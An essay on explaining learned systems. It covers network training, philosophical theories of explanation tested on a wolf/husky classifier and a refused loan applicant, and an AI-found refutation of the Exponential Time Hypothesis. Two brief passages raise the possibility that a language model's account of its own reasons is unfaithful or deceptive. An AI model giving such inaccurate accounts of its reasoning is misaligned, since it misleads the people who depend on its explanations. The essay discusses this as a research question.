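# Explaining learned systems: what it would mean for a machine to know why it acts

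## What it means to know that a system works but not why

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, not from rules that someone wrote. Examples include large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and programs that sort medical images or play Go at championship level. Engineers can read every number inside such a program and measure how often its outputs are right, but they usually cannot say, in terms a person can follow, why it gave a particular output. Computer scientists study this problem in a field called interpretability, a word that also means how well a given kind of person can understand a system through explanations of it. Philosophers study the problem too, because it depends on what an explanation is and what it takes to act for a reason.

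### How a network learns and how it writes

Most of today's prominent learned systems are neural networks. According to *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), the creators of an older, rule-based program determine what it will predict, while the creators of a learning program specify only how it learns to predict. A bank's old lending program might contain a line that refuses anyone whose income is below a set figure. An auditor who finds that line knows why the program refused an applicant, but a network that learned from past loans contains no such line.

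A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph of a mole, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. It multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds an offset, and applies a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

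$$a_l = f(W_l\,a_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where $W_l$ is the table of weights, $b_l$ the list of offsets and $f$ the fixed function. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. The list $a_l$ is an activation: the numbers a network computes at one layer while it processes an input. Once training is over the parameters stay the same from one photograph to the next, whereas the activations differ with every photograph. The last layer gives the output, here perhaps a probability that the mole is cancerous.

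Training sets the parameters. Engineers start with random values, run the network on an example whose right answer they already have, and compute a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is far from that answer. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program nudges all the parameters that way at once:

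$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. This procedure, gradient descent, runs over many examples. No one picks the final value of any parameter or decides what it is for, which is why *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built.

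A language model is a neural network that works on text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In the first and usually longest stage of training, the examples are passages from books, websites and computer code, and the right answer is the token that came next.

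Developers then fine-tune the model by training the same parameters further, either on a smaller set of chosen examples or to raise the score each reply gets. The score may come from people who compare replies or from an automatic test of whether code runs. Much of what users take for a model's character comes from this stage, including how it writes about itself.

Developers train models to write out their working before giving a final answer, in text called a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps, much as a person uses scrap paper. If a user then asks why the model gave its answer, the model generates its reply the same way, by computing a probability for each possible next token given the question and all the text before it. This procedure doesn't guarantee that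 the reply reports what produced the earlier answer.

### Why reading the numbers is not enough

Networks are hard to explain even though researchers have nearly complete access to them. They have every weight, the full layout of the network, and the exact output for any input, and they can repeat experiments perfectly. They can also carry out interventions (deliberate changes to one part of a system or its input, made to see what else changes) at any point and to any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a physicist in a comparable position could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and manipulate each atom at will. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a theory in physics can fail because it does not match the material object, but that a network is itself mathematics and code, which leaves less room for that kind of mismatch. On this view,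 prediction is limited mostly by how hard the network is to make sense of.

Networks are hard to understand partly because they have millions, if not trillions, of parameters. Suppose a language model has a hundred billion parameters and uses each in one multiplication per token. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about 3,000 years to work out a single token. Beisbart and Räz, borrowing a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, call a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

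But reading faster would not help much. Someone who had worked through all the arithmetic for the photograph of the mole could confirm that the output is 0.93 and still not know whether the network had responded to the mole's ragged border or to a ruler that the doctor had laid beside it. According to Beisbart and Räz, the difficulty is that the units in the layers interact in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data. The arithmetic explains the output in the sense that these numbers, multiplied and added in this order, come to 0.93, but it does not show the doctor what mattered in the picture.

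### Knowing that and knowing why

Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so in the *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific knowledge from the fourth century BC. One of his examples is that the planets, unlike the stars, do not twinkle. Someone might reason that whatever does not twinkle is near, that the planets do not twinkle, and that the planets are therefore near. Aristotle accepted this as a proof that the planets are near, but it does not explain why they are near, because the lack of twinkling does not cause the nearness. Reasoning instead that whatever is near does not twinkle, and that the planets are near, explains why they do not twinkle, because the premises include the cause, which is their nearness.

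A sound proof can show that something is true without explaining why. Similarly, if a network labels 95 of 100 new photographs correctly, its users learn that it works on photographs like those, but not why it works.

People often confuse three questions about a learned system: whether its output is correct, why the output is correct, and why the system produced it. Suppose a student writes in an exam that $x$ is 7. The examiner puts 7 into the equation and sees that it fits, and a few lines of algebra show why 7 is the solution. But if the student copied the number from a neighbour, the algebra doesn't explain why she wrote it down.

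### A proof that AI found

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 separates the three questions unusually clearly. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes using a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the row satisfies a rule if at least one of the three switches is in its named position, and the puzzle is to determine whether any setting satisfies every rule. Ten switches allow about a thousand settings, and a few hundred allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

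In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no method escapes this explosive growth. Put exactly, there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ switches needs time $2^{cn}$. Many results about the difficulty of other problems rested on the conjecture. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that it is false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, set out the result on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The model's algorithm solves a puzzle with $n$ switches and $m$ rules in time

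$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any constant $c$ that a defender of the hypothesis proposes.

A computer has checked the proof. OpenAI released it with a version in Lean, a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a machine can test each step against fixed rules of logic. Scientific American, reporting on a different OpenAI proof, wrote that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" correctness. But the machine cannot test whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean, so someone has to read it. After OpenAI's earlier release of several hundred manuscripts on 6 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet checked this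 for the formalised problems. Szeider has checked it for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that still suffices.

Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the new algorithm saves any time. The version that attains the full bound amounts to trying every setting on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the puzzle's switches and rules). No computer could hold an input that large, so nobody will ever learn that the hypothesis is false by timing the program. The proof is the only reason anyone has to believe that it is false.

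It is harder to learn from the same documents why the hypothesis is false. According to 许, Impagliazzo found the first version that OpenAI sent him impossible to read, and he and his colleagues prepared a clearer one before publication. A working group now plans a proof that people can read in full. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts have yet to turn into understanding. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali were quicker, and within days each had posted a proof that gave up the best bounds for simplicity. Fortnow advised readers who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. They had used ChatGPT extensively, but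 the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

Such work was needed before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985, in his first term as a graduate student, his adviser Michael Sipser gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he presented it, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He came to understand the theorem only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante found another way to prove it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a similar experience with an AI proof that went beyond his own 2016 theorem. He presumed the proof was correct, given the Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

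Programmers also work with systems that they know work but don't understand. Code can pass every test and still baffle the person who has to change it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) responds to the complaint that OpenAI's proofs bring no insight by returning to his doctoral research of the 1980s, in which he analysed what programmers said aloud while they maintained software. Knowing why a method works has practical value, because the certificate covers only the theorem as stated, and anyone who wants to know what else the method can do has to understand it. Fortnow, for example, explains that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the standard translation of that problem into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

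None of this explains why the model wrote the proof it wrote. O'Donnell, Kintali, Mazor and Pass wrote about formulas and algorithms, and their papers could be just as good if the original proof had come from an unknown source. The developers' own accounts explain only a little more. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a separate refutation. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. This doesn't explain what led the network to this construction, or what it had learned in training that made the construction likely. For the manuscripts of 6 October, Leech and colleagues counted only ten proofs that came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. A complete transcript would be more informative, but it would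 also be output from the same parameters, and researchers would still need to investigate how it related to what drove the result.

A model may well produce correct proofs because its training rewarded them. That would explain why such a model tends to get things right, but not why it produced this proof rather than another. The models at OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar results independently, and the explanation would fit both equally well.

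Not knowing why a system works does little harm when the system proves theorems, because we can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. A diagnosis or a loan refusal comes with no such proof, so the people who depend on it need some account of how the system reached it, unless a long record of being right can substitute for one.

### Whose ignorance it is

People who complain that nobody knows why a machine acts as it does may mean that no engineer or user can say what caused its output. They may also mean that the machine itself doesn't know its reasons. Either kind of ignorance can exist without the other. The engineers who design a thermostat know exactly why it turns the heating on, but the thermostat doesn't. A woman who takes an umbrella because she heard the forecast can usually say why she took it, although no neuroscientist could trace the decision through her brain.

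Research on the inside of networks could in principle let people fully understand why a machine acts as it does, while the machine itself still knows no more about why it acts than a thermostat does. A language model is more confusing than a thermostat because it gives a fluent first-person answer when someone asks for its reasons, and it takes experiments to find out whether that answer has anything to do with what caused the output.

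## What counts as an explanation of a network's output

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what it takes to explain an event, and some now apply the rival accounts to neural networks. The accounts are easiest to compare on a program with a deliberate fault. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used 20 photographs to train a program to tell wolves from huskies. They picked the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

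A network that Google had already trained on other images turned each photograph into a list of activations, $a$. A formula called logistic regression then turned the list into a probability:

$$p(\text{wolf}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and $b$ is an offset. Training fitted both to the 20 photographs. The program answers "wolf" when the probability is above one half. On 60 new photographs, it answered "wolf" if the photograph showed snow or had some other light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

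The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the program's answers. Eight were right, but the program had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Only 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible reason, and 10 trusted the program. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had most influenced the answer, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted the program.

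"Because of the snow" is clearly close to the right answer to why the program labeled the husky in the snow "wolf", but philosophers disagree about what makes it an explanation and what it leaves out.

### Deducing the label from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the most influential account of explanation, the deductive-nomological account, in 1948 ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). They held that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing where Mars will be from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such a deduction helps us understand an event by showing that we should have expected it.

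For the husky, the deduction can be short or long. The short one has two premises: the program labels every photograph with a snowy background "wolf", and this photograph has a snowy background. The long one derives $p$ from every weight in the network and the brightness of every dot in the picture. Both are valid, but it is unclear whether either contains a law, because a rule about one program holds only until somebody retrains it. Hempel wanted to rule out generalisations that merely happen to be true, such as "all members of the 1964 Greensbury School Board are bald", but he never found a test that satisfied him.

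A deduction can also fail to explain its conclusion. Anyone who knows the sun's angle can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Someone who knows that the program answers "wolf" only when there is a light background can deduce the background from the label, but the label didn't cause the background. A deduction can also include irrelevant premises. Salt that a witch has touched with her wand always dissolves in water, and the program always labels snowy photographs taken on a Tuesday "wolf", but neither the wand nor the day helps explain the result.

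Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for laws that give only probabilities. On this account, the premises must make the outcome highly probable. They can explain a patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection by stating that she took penicillin and that most people who take it recover. Similarly, the snow in the husky's photograph would explain the label "wolf" if the program gave that label to 95 in 100 snowy photographs, but not if it did so for only 30 in 100.

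Wesley Salmon argued that a factor can be relevant to an outcome without making it likely, as long as it changes the outcome's probability. But probabilities don't determine what causes what. If B causes both A and C, the statistics can be the same as when A causes B and B causes C.

### Tracing the process and finding the parts

Salmon later proposed the causal-mechanical account, on which an explanation traces the physical processes that led to an event and the points where they interacted. A real causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball keeps its scuff as it flies, while a dent in a moving shadow lasts only as long as something keeps causing it. For the husky, the explanation would trace how sunlight bounced off the snow into a camera, how the sensor turned the light into electric charge, and how a computer stored the result as a file and ran the program on it, displaying "wolf"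 on a screen.

Light from the dog's fur took the same route as light from the snow, so a complete trace of the husky photograph gives no reason to mention the snow rather than the fur. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out the same difficulty with billiard balls. A cue ball carries both its momentum and a smudge of chalk across the table, and Salmon's account doesn't identify the momentum as what mattered to the collision. Salmon conceded in 1997 that tracing processes was not enough by itself.

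The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, pay more attention to organisation. They define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the thing being explained. To explain how a cell makes a protein, they would name the ribosome and the other molecules involved and describe what each does, in order.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies this to networks that recognise images. The parts include filters, which are small grids of weights, and the layers they belong to. The activities include sliding a filter across the picture, setting negative results to zero and merging neighbouring results. Researchers break the task into smaller operations and look for the parts that carry out each one. For the husky, such an explanation would identify which filters respond to broad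 pale areas low in the picture and show that $w$ turns their activations into a high probability of "wolf".

Philosophers disagree about how much detail such an explanation needs. Craver holds that a famous model of how nerve cells fire was only a "mechanism sketch", because it did not cover the molecules that open and close channels in the cell's membrane. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there need not be one correct way to divide a network into parts. A step that counts as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the level below, and which level matters depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling the network or predicting how it will handle new inputs.

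### Changing the photograph

James Woodward's interventionist account starts from experiments. One thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out what an explanation then needs:

- a true causal generalisation, $E = f(C)$
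- the actual value of the cause, $C = c$, from which the outcome follows
- correct answers, from the same generalisation, about how $E$ would have differed if $C$ had been different.

One would explain the husky's label by replacing the snow with dark grass and leaving the dog unchanged. If the pattern from the 60 photographs holds, the label would change to "husky", whereas recolouring the dog or taking the photograph on a different day would have no effect. This method also gets the direction of the explanation right, since editing the label would not change the snow. The experiments can also correct the explanation. Replacing the snow with pale sand should still give "wolf", which would make "because of the light area at the bottom" a better answer than "because of the snow".

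Such generalisations have limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. The rule about light backgrounds may likewise hold for daylight photographs but fail for drawings.

### When a changed input falls short of a cause

Many tools for explaining AI decisions alter the input and record how the output changes. They report a counterfactual, a statement of what the system would have done if some feature of its input or workings had been different. In *Philosophers have studied 'counterfactuals' for decades*, an article for general readers, Baron imagines a woman, Sara, whose bank refuses her a loan on the advice of an AI system. The bank finds that a higher income would have changed the result and tells her that her income was too low. Baron objects that the bank has found only a correlation between income and score, and that an explanation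 needs a cause.

Baron's academic paper, *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023), is more favourable to the method. He applies Woodward's test to the model's own inputs. If the bank changes the income figure, keeps every other figure the same and gets a different result, then income is a cause of the result. This is an experiment, not just a correlation, since the bank made the change itself. Comparing Sara with richer applicants would not show that income is a cause, because they also differ from her in other ways, just as snowy photographs differ from grassy ones in season and light as well as in snow.

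Even deliberate changes can mislead, for example when they alter several things at once. Replacing snow with grass changes brightness, colour and texture together. Baron treats such a group of inputs as jointly a cause, and each member as part of a cause, so the experiment shows that something about the background mattered, but not what.

These tools also usually report only the smallest changes that would alter the result. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that measures distance between applicants so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income or savings. Race might then be a cause of an applicant's rejection without appearing in the list of changes he receives. Baron concludes that the method always finds some genuine causal information but is not guaranteed to find all of it.

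A single counterfactual also explains little, even when it is true. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs a causal equation to support it. One edited photograph that the network labels "husky" gives one value of Woodward's $f$ and little information about how the network will label the next photograph.

Finally, something can cause a program's output without causing anything outside the program. Snow makes the program answer "wolf" but doesn't affect whether the animal is one. If Sara really earned more, her savings would probably rise too, so the bank's calculation, which holds everything else fixed, may not describe any future she could have.

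### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example is a warped conductor in a power station. An engineer might ask why this conductor is warped when the one beside it is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight last week, and the answers could be quite different. Baron therefore defines causal understanding of a model as knowing what caused it to give one output rather than another.

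The snow explains why the program answered "wolf" rather than "husky", but not why it answered "wolf" rather than "teapot", since it had only two labels to choose from. With more labels, it matters more which alternative the answer is compared with. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Google's network a picture for which its top answers were electric guitar (32%), acoustic guitar (24%) and Labrador (21%). The guitar was acoustic, and they attributed the mistake to the fretboard. A fretboard is a good reason to answer "guitar" rather than "Labrador", but both kinds of guitar have one, so explaining why the network ranked "electric" above "acoustic" requires more detail about what it responded to.

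Van Fraassen went further and argued that context also determines what counts as relevant to an answer. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that, without some limit on relevance, the position of the stars could explain the date of a person's death. We can accept van Fraassen's point about alternatives without accepting his claim about relevance. Once someone has asked why "wolf" rather than "husky", whether the snow made the difference doesn't depend on the questioner.

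### Training history and present mechanism

A person who asks "Why 'wolf'?" may also want to know how the program came to work this way. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, points out that a network's output depends on its input, while the function it computes depends on its training data and the procedure that fitted it. An explanation by present mechanism traces the calculation from the photograph through the weights to the label. An explanation by training history attributes the values of $w$ to the fact that every wolf among the 20 photographs stood in snow.

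Neither can replace the other. If someone typed the same weights in by hand, the program would label the husky "wolf" for the same present reasons, even with no training history. And the 20 photographs don't determine what the program learned from them. Wolves and huskies have different faces, so another learning procedure might have found a rule about faces that fit the same pictures equally well. Only examining the trained program shows which rule it uses.

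Engineers often need a system's training history to repair it. Buijsman's example is face recognition, which was far less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data made up mostly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced it. Training history explains less about single outputs. The 20 photographs help explain why the program relies on snow, but explaining why it labelled one new picture "wolf" and the next "husky" also requires looking at those two pictures.

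### Whether complexity can remove an explanation

Engineers often describe a trade-off in which more accurate networks are more complex and therefore harder to explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think this confuses explaining with understanding. Their argument has three premises:

1. An output is explainable if someone can give an accurate account of it with the structure that a recognised theory of explanation requires. The account need not be simple or satisfying, and nobody has to understand it.
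2. The outputs of neural networks meet this condition on four theories: the deductive-nomological, inductive-statistical, causal-mechanical and new mechanist ones.
3. Making an explanation of any of these kinds more complex does not stop it from being an explanation of that kind.

A network's outputs can therefore be explained no matter how complex the network becomes. Complexity only makes the explanations harder for people to understand.

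In support of the first premise, they point out that people can have an explanation before understanding it, as students often do. For the second, they use the example of a program that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in tests it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories. A deductive explanation of one of its answers would list all the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the program chooses the most probable category. A statistical explanation of the program's accuracy would cite its training procedure and data. Causal and mechanistic explanations would cite its nodes, layers and signals.

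The third premise is clearest for deductive explanations. Suppose the label follows from a law $L$ and some facts $E$. If we replace $L$ with a longer list of laws that together imply it, the label still follows. Adding parts to a mechanism is similar. As Erasmus and colleagues write, "Complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less." The premise is weaker for statistical explanations, because new facts can lower the probability of the outcome, and Hempel required a high probability. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation is then less successful but still has the same form, a more lenient standard than Hempel's.

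They leave out Woodward's account because they read it as requiring explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", and they don't think such virtues should decide whether something is explainable at all. This is a poor reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward ties explanation to useful goals such as control, but not to the psychology of an audience. For example, how the program would have answered with grass behind the husky depends on the program, not on the audience.

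### Páez's objection

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, the claim is trivial, because something produced every output. The claim is false if it means that someone can always state the explanation truthfully. Erasmus and colleagues are interested in explanations that researchers can give, so they reject the first reading, and the dispute is about the second.

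Páez objects to applying each of the four theories to networks. He argues that Hempel's laws are general, whereas a list of weights is a long string of particular facts about one program. The list must also be true, and he thinks nobody can verify that it is, because many different settings of the hidden layers would produce equivalent models. The statistical explanation only repeats that the program is reliable, and it explains the program's accuracy rather than the single output in question. Nodes pass each other numbers rather than physical quantities, so he regards talk of causes and mechanisms in networks as an analogy.

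Nearly all of this is an objection to the second premise, and it does not refute the third. If Páez is right, the outputs of networks never had explanations of these four kinds, so complexity cannot have taken them away.

Páez's weakest point against the second premise is the one about verification. If many settings of the weights give equivalent models, nobody can work out the weights from the predictions alone, but an engineer who has the file can read them. His worry does apply to outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model.

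The point about laws is better, though Páez writes earlier in the chapter that the abstract nature of these models makes them "akin to a law of nature". The formula for $p$ covers any photograph given to the program, but it describes only that program. A similar problem arises in biology, where Mendel's law of segregation, about how parents pass on genes, has exceptions and yet appears in good explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether to call it a law or stop requiring explanations to include laws. The difficulty may therefore lie more with Hempel's theory than with networks.

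Páez is right about the statistical explanation. The 41,479 mammograms may help explain why the program is accurate, but not why it called one woman's tissue dense.

Buijsman agrees with Páez that a network is a mathematical object and that, strictly speaking, only the computer running it contains causes. He still keeps Woodward's questions about what the output would have been for a different input, because anyone can answer them by running the program. Rabiza treats the nodes of a network as abstractions from parts of the hardware, and admits that this needs more discussion. The disagreement makes little practical difference in the husky case. When the program runs on a laptop, physical events put the word "wolf" on the screen, and editing the snow out of the image file changes those events.

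Páez thinks a counterfactual theory like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice for Erasmus and colleagues, although he doubts the existing tools, which can give drastically different explanations after small changes to the input. Erasmus and colleagues' conclusion looks safest on the counterfactual theory, which they left out. Their conclusion is also true on the deductive theory, but in a way that would disappoint most people who ask for an explanation, because a list of every weight and every pixel in the photograph would count as one even though it doesn't mention snow.

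## What makes an explanation understandable to people

An explanation, such as a list of every weight in a network, can exist without anyone understanding it. Understanding also depends on the reader, so an explanation that helps one person may not help another. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that attempts to make AI explainable lack a clear goal until researchers say what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision.

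### What a person who understands can do

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, proposes that a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, meaning that she accepts the explanation and can use its information about what causes what. He leaves open whether there are other routes to understanding. On his definition, someone who understands why the program answered "wolf" can work out what it would answer if the same dog stood on grass, and could pick a photograph likely to fool it. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding by what a person can do.

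This definition separates understanding from the feeling of having understood. Fleisher reports that philosophers widely agree that understanding is more than an "aha!" feeling. A student can feel they understood a lecture and then fail the first exercise. Checking every step does not guarantee understanding either, as Fortnow found with Håstad's manuscript.

Understanding also comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands better than most people why wildfires have become more frequent, but someone who knows only about rising temperatures and drought understands it to some extent. So an explanation for a bank's customer does not have to teach her everything the bank's engineers know.

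### Three answers to a refused applicant

Suppose Sara, the loan applicant in Baron's example, applies to a bank that uses a network with 50,000 weights to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The bank lends only when the estimate is below 20%. Sara earns €31,000 a year and owes €9,000. The network's estimate for her is 23%, so the bank refuses the loan, and she asks why.

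The bank could send Sara an accurate list of all 50,000 weights, with instructions for combining them with the entries on her form. An engineer could load it onto a laptop and try out other incomes, but Sara could do nothing with it.

The bank could instead tell Sara the smallest change that would have led to approval: with an income of €34,000 and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 19%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answers of this kind to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, Sara can complain, and if not, she knows roughly how much more she would need to earn. But she still doesn't know whether paying off some of her debt would also have worked, or whether her postcode counted against her.

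What Sara doesn't know could be the most important part, even if the bank is honest, unlike the one Baron imagined. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that if gender or race made the biggest difference, the bank could not turn that into advice on how to get approved, because Sara cannot act on it. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as the bank makes clear that it is advice, not an explanation of the decision.

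Finally, the bank could write, "You are a risk." Sara would follow this at once, and might even feel that she understood the refusal. But the sentence only repeats the network's output in words, and the bank could send it to everyone it refuses. The sentence gives her no way to find a mistake or predict how the bank would treat her if her circumstances changed.

### Who is asking

The list of weights would be more useful to the bank's engineers than the advice about income. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds a theory on this kind of difference. Following Humphreys, he considers a program opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does. The knowledge needed depends on the person's role.

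To sort the roles, he borrows from David Marr, who studied human vision and in 1982 distinguished three levels at which scientists can explain a system that processes information. At the computational level they ask what the system does and why that suits its surroundings. At the algorithmic level they ask how it does it, step by step, and at the implementational level, where in the hardware the steps take place. Zednik applies these questions to a program that assesses loan applications:

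| Person | Main question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who enters the data | What? | The format for dates of birth, and which output to pass on |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why? | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Why? | Which facts about her contributed to the result |
| Regulator or auditor | Why? | Whether the program links a foreign birthplace with high risk |
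| Developer | How and where? | Which categories the network has learned, and which hardware does the work |

A why-question, in the sense used here, asks what the network's numbers stand for in the world and which pattern there the network follows. The answer for Sara might be that past customers with low incomes repaid less often. Zednik describes this as looking out at the environment instead of inside the machine. Developers do have to look inside, because they may need to change the program. Zednik imagines a network that has combined many entries into a category resembling "foolhardy". An engineer would have to find that category before she could correct it.

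The theory explains why one document rarely satisfies everybody, but it draws the line between applicants and developers too sharply. One of Zednik's reasons for keeping "how" from applicants is that they own their data, while the company owns the program's data structures. Ownership has no bearing on what would help Sara understand the refusal. If she takes the bank to court, her lawyer may well need to know how the network combined her income with her debts. Zednik also deliberately ignores differences between people in the same role, although an applicant who is a statistician could use a much fuller answer than most.

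### Explaining by beliefs and aims

People can explain decisions to one another without describing what went on in anyone's brain. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, imagines a council that bans buildings above a certain height. A resident who wants to know why could in theory ask for scans of the councillors' brains, but it would be far more useful to hear that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to keep them pleasant.

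Zerilli argues that an explanation of this form will often be enough to assess whether a machine's decision was justified, provided it also predicts the machine's behaviour. When a program takes over an official's job, he thinks we should start by holding it to the standard we applied to the official, whose brain was no easier to interpret than a neural network.

He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, without claiming that networks literally have beliefs. In this stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent and predict its actions from the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. Someone playing against a chess program does well to assume that it knows the rules and the position and wants to win. Calculating the flow of electrons through the computer would be more exact but far too slow.

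For a program that scores prisoners due for parole, the "beliefs" include the facts about each prisoner and the generalisations the network picked up in training. The aim is to assign a score that reflects the risk of reoffending. Suppose one generalisation is that prisoners over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. Anyone who knew this, and knew of no other rule that applied, could predict that an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 would get a low score. If the program instead associated Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner who learned this could cite it to challenge his score in court. The explanation lets someone who knows the relevant standards, such as those of fair sentencing, assess the decision, but it does not show that the decision was right.

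The bank could tell Sara that the program is meant to avoid loans that won't be repaid, and that it treats income and debts like hers, taken together, as a sign that a customer will not repay. Unlike "You are a risk", this explanation contains a claim she can dispute, perhaps by showing that she repaid two earlier loans on the same income.

But Zerilli's test for whether such an explanation is true is too weak. He agrees that the factors it cites must have been the ones at work, but to verify this he asks only that it predict decisions significantly better than chance. Suppose the network responds to postcodes, and most people with low incomes live in a few poor districts. The belief about income would then predict most of the refusals and still be the wrong explanation. The bank could find this out by changing only the postcode on Sara's form, or by looking at well-paid applicants from the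 same districts. Fleisher is stricter and holds that the bank has not given an applicant the explanation she is owed if it tells her that her income was too low when something else drove the decision.

Zerilli also assumes that the machine has no motive to deceive. The assumption is reasonable for a program that outputs only a score, but it needs closer examination for a language model that writes its own account of its reasons.

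### What European law requires

In a case about a mobile phone contract, the European Union's highest court considered what the subject of an automated decision may ask for. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

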